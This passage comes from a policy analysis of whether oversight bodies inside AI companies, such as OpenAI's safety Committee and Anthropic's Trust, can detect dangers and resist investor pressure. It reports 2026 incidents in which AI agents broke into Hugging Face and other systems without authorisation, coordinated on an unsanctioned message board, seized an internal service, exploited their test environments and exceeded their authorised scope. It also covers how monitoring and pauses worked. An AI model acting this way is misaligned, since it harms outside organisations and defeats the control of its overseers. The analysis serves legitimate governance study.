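*When Organizations Rule* (2011), a study of American employment discrimination cases by Lauren Edelman and colleagues, found that judges increasingly treated the existence of internal structures, such as grievance procedures, as a sign that an employer had complied, without examining whether the structures worked. A judge or regulator could treat an AI company's safety committee the same way. To guard against this, lawmakers could specify that having a committee is not a defence in itself and require evidence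 of what the committee did.

### Capture and paid auditors

Regulators who meet the same few companies every quarter may come to share those companies' views. California's agreement gives some grounds for concern because it opens by praising OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment concerns keeping the headquarters in the state. An attorney general who wants a company to stay has a reason to be lenient. Yet Bonta sued OpenAI within 13 months of signing, so the relationship did not stop him from acting after a serious and public failure. It might still discourage action over smaller breaches that nobody else can see.

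Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. The September review shows that such groups would be willing to do the work. With the Committee's contract and staffing records, the groups could have checked many of the things they presumed.

Like embedded evaluators, auditors have a reason to please the company that chose them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a solution with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely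 that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their emissions.

The Gujarat auditors measured smoke and waste water against clear limits. An auditor of a frontier model has to judge whether a test was good enough, so a second auditor might disagree in good faith. That makes audits harder to recheck, but it is no reason to let a developer choose its auditor. Illinois could improve its annual audits by assigning auditors and collecting their fees itself.

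### Small agencies

Public authorities have far fewer AI specialists than the companies they supervise. An agency that cannot judge a safety framework may approve a bad one, which would carry the state's endorsement. Defenders reply that enforced self-regulation makes better use of scarce staff, since the company pays for daily monitoring and the agency checks the monitors. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that agencies would struggle to approve thousands of separate rulebooks. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so approval should be manageable if the agency can hire a few people who understand the tests.

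The threatened punishment must also be severe enough for managers to care. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion and, if a company kept resisting, to move through warnings and fines towards the loss of its licence. American states have few of the harsher penalties. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. But when OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). For a company of that size, a court order to change how it tests models would matter much more than the fines.

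## Do embedded bodies know more and act sooner than regulators?

Defenders of embedded bodies say that people inside a company see dangers first and can act on them within days. This claim can be checked against several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems without permission, because many of the dates are now public. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company realised its agents were connected to the attack on Hugging Face, far earlier than any regulator could have. But the staff did not understand them, and no public account shows that the Committee or the Trust learned of any of these incidents in time to prevent harm.

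### When each party knew

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders were told | Who disclosed it | Who ordered the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July | OpenAI staff reporting to executives; no order from the Committee on record |
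| OpenAI agent gets into the Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September; the public on 24 September | Australia's prime minister | Services Australia took the portal offline; unclear who decided at OpenAI |
| Claude models get into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | The organisations on 27 July; the public on 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic; unclear who within the company |
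| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a UK government test | Before 4 August | Unclear | By 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic; unclear who within the company |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about other activity by the company's agents. Staff connected the agents to Hugging Face the following day, a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

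In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that the response was "not good enough".

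The Australian government was not especially quick either. Its cybersecurity staff read the email about 36 hours after it arrived and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on the 19th. The agency had gone 12 weeks without noticing the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have noticed it without OpenAI's email. This supports the defenders' argument about information, because a public body cannot respond to an event that only the company knows about.

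Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a testing contractor, Irregular, had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding, and that the affected companies had not noticed the breaches. The earliest incident dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar told Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's trustees can ask for information, but they would have needed a reason to ask for those transcripts.

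State laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law necessarily covers incidents of this kind, but the deadlines are a useful comparison. OpenAI went public about Hugging Face a day after making the connection, well inside both limits, and a deadline would have added little because the victim had already raised the alarm. A deadline would have helped much more with Medicare, where nobody outside the company knew. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have produced a warning two weeks before OpenAI's email, and a 72-hour limit nearly four weeks before.

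### Warnings that stayed with the staff

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A more serious alert came on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and spent two days on fixes. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

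OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It also says the significance of the messages between agents was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. If those leaders did not understand the warnings, they could hardly have explained them to the Committee. The most important decision in June was also an operational one, made by on-call staff far below board level.

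The Committee was also badly placed because most of the damage came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and only a small number of employees used. OpenAI had promised to brief the Committee on major releases, so a test of this prototype might not have reached its agenda, however attentive the members were.

A committee could have done more about a slower problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own test environment. Directors with months to act and a machine learning researcher as their chair could reasonably have asked about this, but it is unclear whether they did.

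### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It began disabling the evaluation on 20 July, had shut down work on the whole family of research models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. In August it disclosed a wider pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI was also worried that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

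Altman announced the August pause himself, writing in a post, "We have paused some frontier RL training." The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, which quotes the post, does not mention the Committee. In July, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the Committee and regularly briefing its members on new controls. OpenAI's technical report describes teams from across the company reporting to executive leadership throughout the response. Neither OpenAI account describes the Committee ordering a halt or approving a restart.

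Committee members may have pressed for the pauses privately. Their earlier requests for delays stayed secret until Kolter testified, so the company's silence is weak evidence that the Committee did nothing.

It is just as hard to tell who decided on Anthropic's pauses. The company suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly halted its internal ones, Reuters reported when the external tests resumed at the end of August. It also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. These reports attribute the decisions to the company, and it is not publicly known whether the trustees requested the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The trustees receive an unredacted copy of the company's safety plans, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* notes that every full-time employee does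 too.

If management ordered all of this, then executives can slow down without being forced to, at least after a public embarrassment. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman later discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. But if the orders came from management, the embedded bodies would then have changed nothing on these occasions.

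In its plan for future incidents, OpenAI says it will clarify who decides to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a return to normal, which shows how unsettled these responsibilities were. The published plan gives none of these decisions to the Committee. The Committee would be best suited to approving a restart, since by then there is usually time to read the evidence and the commercial pressure to resume is strong.

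### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

OpenAI's earlier board had a legal right to supervise the company and still missed important news. Helen Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Toner, he several times gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well they were working.

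Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection. The ChatGPT episode also has a fairly innocent explanation, since OpenAI launched it as a research preview and few people there expected it to become a famous product. But this is hardly reassuring, because the Committee's briefings also depend on somebody recognising a release as major.

*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned the test.

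Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified in a deposition for Musk's case in October 2025. He said he had compiled a long memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors, drawing largely on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. So the board became better informed once senior staff decided to bypass the chief executive. The Committee now has better formal rights than that board did, and its chair can attend the company's board meetings. But attending would not have revealed the test in India, because nobody mentioned it at the meeting.

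### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found some of this behaviour in its own work. On 4 August it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services when its task did not require it, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the model did not have to escape to get online.

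Anthropic later acknowledged that its own pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment this severe. A public institute with good engineers can therefore find problems that the developer's tests miss. But it works with developers by agreement and cannot order them to change a model or hand over their records.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, got a closer look at the events at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that its models were after the solutions to a test. The investigators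 concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

The researchers had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data for the last visit because they had pointed out gaps. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. It also excluded its investigation process and planned fixes from the review. The researchers learned a great deal about what the agents had done, but they had no mandate to establish which managers knew about it, or when.

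METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour across major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data.

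### Who can compel an answer

On 10 August, Casar and 28 other members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether it had rules for escalating such incidents to its leadership and had followed them. They also asked it to publish its logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs and had left many questions open, including how often an internal model had exceeded its authorised limits in the past year.

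A letter from 29 members of Congress had not produced a number, but California's attorney general later obtained at least a partial answer to a similar question through a formal investigation. The state's lawsuit, which came four months after the attack, counted more than 80 incidents.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger formal powers, but it gained them three weeks after the attack and sent its first binding requests for information three weeks after that. The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether this duty covers the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says it never put the main model on the market. The research prototype therefore exposed a similar weakness in the Committee's promised briefings and Europe's reporting rules, which both concentrate on models that other people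 can use.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating the leading AI developers. The commission can demand documents too, though it usually keeps investigations confidential until it acts. A bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act faster by allowing the secretary of homeland security to order a model shut down after certain incidents, but The Next Web reported in early September that the bill was still in committee.

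Even a parliament may fail to get a company's chief executive to testify. Altman declined to appear before Australia's October inquiry and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon did give useful evidence, including OpenAI's reasons for its delay, and the company told the inquiry that it would support compulsory incident reporting. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI had by then started monitoring training runs in real time and had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

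| Who | Access | Speed in 2026 | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff | Models, logs and test records | Missed or misread early signs; halted tests within about a day of recognising a problem | Direct control of the systems |
| The Committee | Briefings from the company | No public record of action on the incidents before the breach | Can halt a release; less clear for internal research |
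| The Trust | Safety plans, notices and information on request | No public record of action on the incidents | Can replace some directors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of the models | Reported on 4 August | None over developers |
| METR and Redwood | Six days on site, with transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Published on 26 August | None |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models on demand | First formal requests on 24 August | Orders and fines |
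| Members of Congress, by letter | What the company chose to send | Partial reply after three weeks | None without a subpoena |
| California's attorney general | Documents under subpoena | Lawsuit four months after the attack | Subpoenas and court orders |

### Stopping a test the same day

Insiders' clearest remaining advantage is control of the systems. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it saw signs of trouble, without having to prove that anyone had broken a law. A regulator would first need to hear about the problem and then establish its authority to intervene.

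OpenAI has since sped up its own response. Its monitoring software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. No board could act that quickly, but directors can check that staff obey the rule when an important training run is at stake, and decide more carefully whether the run should restart.

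The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for a company's staff than for its trustees or board committees. The Committee still has an advantage, because it can delay a release on a suspicion that would never satisfy a court. Kolter's testimony indicates that it has at least asked for delays. The Trust cannot delay a release itself, because it has to work through directors.

To use that power in a case like Hugging Face, the Committee would need to hear about serious alerts while staff were still deciding what to do. California's law requires companies to share staff reports of danger with directors at least every quarter, which would probably have been too slow. If an employee had reported what the team saw in late May, a director might not have read the report until the end of June or later. A rule that sent the most serious alerts straight to the Committee's chair would take almost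 no effort. Under that rule, Kolter would have heard about the compromised service on 5 July and had two days to ask whether the evaluations should resume.

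## Can embedded bodies withstand investors, staff and competitors?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him on 22 November. This is the clearest test so far of an oversight body inside an AI company, because the directors had all the legal power they needed and still had to reverse their decision. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and they chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out. OpenAI had also told investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

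The episode is good evidence on whether a board can hold to a decision under pressure, but weaker evidence on safety decisions in particular. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that safety concerns apparently played some part.

### Five days at OpenAI

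Altman learned of his dismissal at noon on a video call. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, left the company the same day, and Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Two days later the board agreed to Altman's return, and of the four directors only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

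Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit arm but had no vote on the nonprofit's board, which told it about Altman's dismissal only moments beforehand. Microsoft publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI under Murati but privately pressed for Altman's return. It also had leverage as a supplier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that much of Microsoft's investment apparently took the form of cloud computing credits. Altman had acknowledged earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft did not need to threaten this, because its offer of jobs to everyone at OpenAI made the employees' threat to leave believable.

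Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, campaigned for Altman too. They had no votes either, but they were buying employees' shares. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some were withdrawing from those purchases and considering valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero. Employees therefore had a lot to lose. When Thrive completed a purchase of employees' shares in February 2024, the price valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

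The employees' threat to quit was probably decisive, because it would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a correct reading of OpenAI's founding documents, but the staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them.

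It is harder to say how much the money mattered to the people who signed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Others may have signed because they trusted Altman, disliked the board's brief explanation or expected their colleagues to leave anyway, and the letter does not show whether they acted for these reasons or for money.

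OpenAI's current Committee has a better chance of winning a smaller dispute. Few engineers would resign over a three-week launch delay, and Kolter testified that management did not push back when the Committee asked for delays. The 2023 board, by contrast, made the decision most likely to unite everyone against it. But the Committee's legal powers would not protect it from a similar revolt if it blocked a model that the value of the staff's shares depended on.

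### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments over time. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to save money by dumping waste in a river. A shareholder who owns one share in a million would give up $30 to keep the river clean. But refusing to sell would almost certainly not stop the takeover, so she sells and takes the extra $10. If the others reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though they all wanted it to fail. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start dumping the waste themselves. Hart and Zingales added that many directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

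Their remedies take power away from shareholders, for instance by giving some shares extra votes or entrenching a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protected them from the wrong people. In 2023 both companies had what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", indispensable employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, rather than a mass of small shareholders who might sell to a bidder.

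Ordinary employees and suppliers tend to be cautious. Someone on a fixed salary gains little if a risky strategy succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, and a supplier mainly wants the company to survive and pay its bills. Shares make employees more willing to take risks because they offer a huge gain if the strategy succeeds. AI engineers also have little fear of unemployment, since rivals compete to hire them. They therefore want much the same thing as a venture capitalist, but unlike a venture capitalist they can stop the company's work by leaving.

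The chapter presents its account of OpenAI as speculation, and the staff's mixed motives are another reason for caution. Even so, it identifies a weakness that the lawyers who design these structures can easily miss. A cloud company's influence comes from the computers it supplies, so Microsoft could have influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a vote over its board. Anthropic's listing gave Amazon and Google mostly shares without a general vote, which would reassure anyone worried about a shareholder revolt but does not reduce their influence as suppliers.

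A company could try to change its staff's incentives. The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Such awards usually run for three years, which is long enough to penalise a privacy breach but too short to cover a danger that appears a decade later. Somebody also has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted would be a poor choice. The chapter proposes giving that job to an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Trust.

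A company could also borrow from lenders who care about its mission and use the cash to pay staff, so that fewer of them need shares. One proposed bond would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce everyone else's stake. Finding enough such lenders is difficult. OpenAI justified its move away from capped profits by saying that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of its research.

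The chapter also finds a bias in how the Trust's terms are enforced. The company and long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees, and might well if the trustees damaged the business. They have little reason to sue trustees who let a dangerous but profitable model through. Trustees who worry about lawsuits therefore have more to fear from being strict than from being lax.

### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

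Fried and Reiter accept that such bodies may do too little but warn that they may also do too much. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. They could find only three companies that had combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

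Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, after the ice cream maker's shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-member board with nine independent directors, who would choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The independent directors were responsible for the brand's integrity and its social mission, which had mainly concerned causes such as sustainable farming and charity.

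Unilever and the independent directors kept their disputes private for about two decades. The directors say they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped it. In July 2021 they decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. They wanted to end sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law did not allow Zinger to refuse customers because of where they lived, so the practical choice was to sell everywhere he operated or to leave Israel.

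At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose main fund held $111 million in shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the disputed territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

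The directors then sued Unilever, which settled in December 2022 by agreeing to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups. A second lawsuit followed in 2024. By the end of 2025 Unilever had moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, and the former directors are challenging the changes in court.

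Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", because the guardians harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom news reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to start competing companies.

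The Ben & Jerry's dispute may have caused only a small part of Unilever's $10 billion loss in share value. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the boycott announcement, and the headline of the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. At OpenAI, nobody knows whether Murati and Sutskever would have stayed if the board had never acted, and Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well" have become less safe. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though this does not refute his account.

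Investors' losses matter less to the public than to the investors. As Fried and Reiter acknowledge, guardians who cost investors money but advanced their mission would be doing what the company created them to do. An oversight body that never cost investors money would be a poor safeguard against a profitable but dangerous model.

Other mission-controlled companies offer little reassurance. A trust that supports a children's school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that pays for medical research controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have public shareholders and have avoided this kind of conflict. But the school and the research depend on the companies' profits, so the trust and the foundation want much the same thing as other investors. An oversight body inside an AI company might have to stop it from selling its best product, which would put the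 body in conflict with investors.

OpenAI's Foundation is a partial exception, because it owned 26 per cent of the business after the 2025 restructuring. Fried and Reiter point out that its directors can spend the Foundation's share of any profits on causes they favour. A director could sincerely conclude that delaying a launch would lead to more deaths, through lost medical grants, than it would prevent. The stake makes the Foundation less likely to wreck the company, but also less independent of the company's commercial success than Anthropic's trustees are.

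### A body that investors can end

For these reasons, Fried and Reiter see an advantage in what they call Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of stockholders end the Trust without its consent. Trustees who know they can lose their positions will avoid provoking most of the owners, and if they misjudge what the owners will accept, the owners can remove them. Fried told Fortune that the guardians can push things in a certain direction but "can't go too far" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In their summary of the paper, Fried and Reiter expect any future company that installs guardians to copy the switch.

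Their preference mainly reflects the investors' point of view. They do not claim to know whether OpenAI's more strongly protected guardians are good for society, and they concede that a kill switch would substantially weaken an oversight body's ability to protect the public.

An oversight body that investors can remove may yield to them, but one that nobody can remove is accountable to no one. Anthropic's arrangement risks the first problem. OpenAI's 2023 board had both, since no investor could dismiss its directors and they still gave way within five days. Ben & Jerry's directors looked just as secure until a new owner changed the bylaws.

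Fried and Reiter argue that investors would probably not use the switch if humanity really were in danger, or would fear public anger and government intervention if they did. They expect investors to reserve it for trustees who behave unreasonably. This is plausible in an obvious emergency, but much less convincing when the trustees have three ambiguous test results and management has a confident explanation for each, because the two sides would disagree about whether there was an emergency. The switch could also influence trustees without being used. A trustee might soften an objection to avoid a fight, and there would be no vote for outsiders to find.

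Supporters of state-backed bodies would make the body answer to a public authority instead of investors. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general partly do this. Fried and Reiter doubted in May that the attorneys general would have the will, resources or political influence to enforce them. California's lawsuit in November suggests that at least one of them has the will, although the suit relies on other laws. Fried also told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms. That request would be a much better test of the arrangement than the lawsuit, because the attorneys general would have to defend the Committee when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

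Even an ideal body would control only one company. If it makes that company abandon a profitable but dangerous project, competitors can take up the project, perhaps by hiring the engineers who worked on it. Fried and Reiter expect this to discourage OpenAI's present directors from slowing the company's research, especially now that several rivals have caught up. The risk that competitors will continue abandoned projects is also a good argument for binding every developer to the same rule.

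### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Competitors put Anthropic's commitments under this kind of pressure in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Fried and Reiter, Anthropic had previously paused work on models that could be classed as dangerous but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) similarly reports that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead.

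Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The new policy replaces the old promise with published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. These have some value because outsiders can criticise the reports. A company that expects to break a promise is also more honest if it withdraws the promise first.

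Critics said the company had given way to competition. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Fried and Reiter likewise blame competitive pressure for the change. The criticism is strong because competition was the reason for making a promise at all. A company with a two-year lead can pause without being overtaken and needs no rule to make it do so. The rule no longer applies when a rival is three weeks behind, which is when it matters.

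The Trust's part in this is mostly unknown. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the board had to consult the Trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment. They were also entitled to elect a majority of the board at the time, though they may no longer be. Anthropic has not published their advice. They may have agreed with the company's argument, which many people who worry about AI also find persuasive, or they may have objected and lost, or said very little. Outsiders can conclude only that Anthropic's best-known safety promise lapsed when the Trust's formal power was near its height.

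A company can pause training without a written promise to do so. Anthropic suspended some training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, months after it had dropped the pledge. But it did so after discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and nobody outside the company could have made it keep to the pause.

### Expensive restraint

Better evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure came in late September 2026, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI was competing with several companies of similar ability, and no US law in force required it to shelve the model.

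This decision could still fit the view that profit always prevails, because the release may have become a bad business risk. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, California was investigating OpenAI, and customers have little use for an agent that ignores its instructions. A second public failure might have cost the company far more than a missed launch. OpenAI also had a recent model to sell in the meantime, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release earlier in September.

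The public record does not show whether the Committee or management stopped the launch. Both had the power to do so. If the Committee ordered it, this would be the strongest known case of an embedded body at a frontier developer overcoming commercial pressure. If management decided alone, the case shows that executives can exercise restraint, perhaps because they expected the Committee or a regulator to object. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing when the Committee first discussed the model and what it decided, neither of which would reveal a trade secret.

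The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's claim in its prospectus that it gave up substantial revenue by holding back its most capable model. The restraint may have been real and expensive, but Dario Amodei and his co-founders created the company's safety commitments, and a decision they would have made without the Trust does not show that the Trust can overrule them.

### Anthropic as a listed company

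Before Anthropic's shares were listed, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She said competition from cheaper Chinese models that answer almost any question might tempt American companies to relax their own limits. By December 2026, no dispute between Anthropic's trustees and management had become public, but the shares had been trading for only a few weeks, too short a time to show how the company will respond to that pressure.

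The sale did show that investors will accept a trust. They paid about $94 billion for shares in a company whose trustees may one day object to its most profitable product. They had few precedents, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. But Anthropic had already given its founders most of the general vote and a say over the deciding board seat, so the sale is weak evidence of what investors would have paid for a company with a stronger Trust.

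The listing also changed who can use the kill switch. Fried and Reiter praised it in May as a way for a supermajority of investors to restrain the trustees. On Mowshowitz's and Tallarita's readings, founders and employees can now overrule the trustees together, while outside investors cannot do so alone. Fortune's headline about a mission that Wall Street can veto is therefore out of date. The executives whom the Trust is supposed to check, and the staff whom *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes as the greater danger, are now best placed to overrule the trustees.

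Staff loyalty saved Altman's job at OpenAI, but at Anthropic it could protect the trustees. The risk to the trustees is greatest if founders and employees agree that a launch is safe and the trustees do not, because nobody else inside the company would then have both the power and the motive to support them.

Being a public company could ease the pressure from staff in one respect. In 2023, OpenAI's employees feared the collapse of a share sale that was perhaps their only chance for some time to turn their shares into money. Employees who can sell on an exchange depend less on any single deal, but they can also see the same day how each rumour of a delay affects their savings.

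Fried sees a drawback for the business even when the arrangement works well. Managers must persuade the trustees or their chosen directors as well as investors, and he told Gioino that this can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company. People who think AI companies move too fast might consider that slowdown the purpose of the Trust.

### Google, DeepMind Health and Axon

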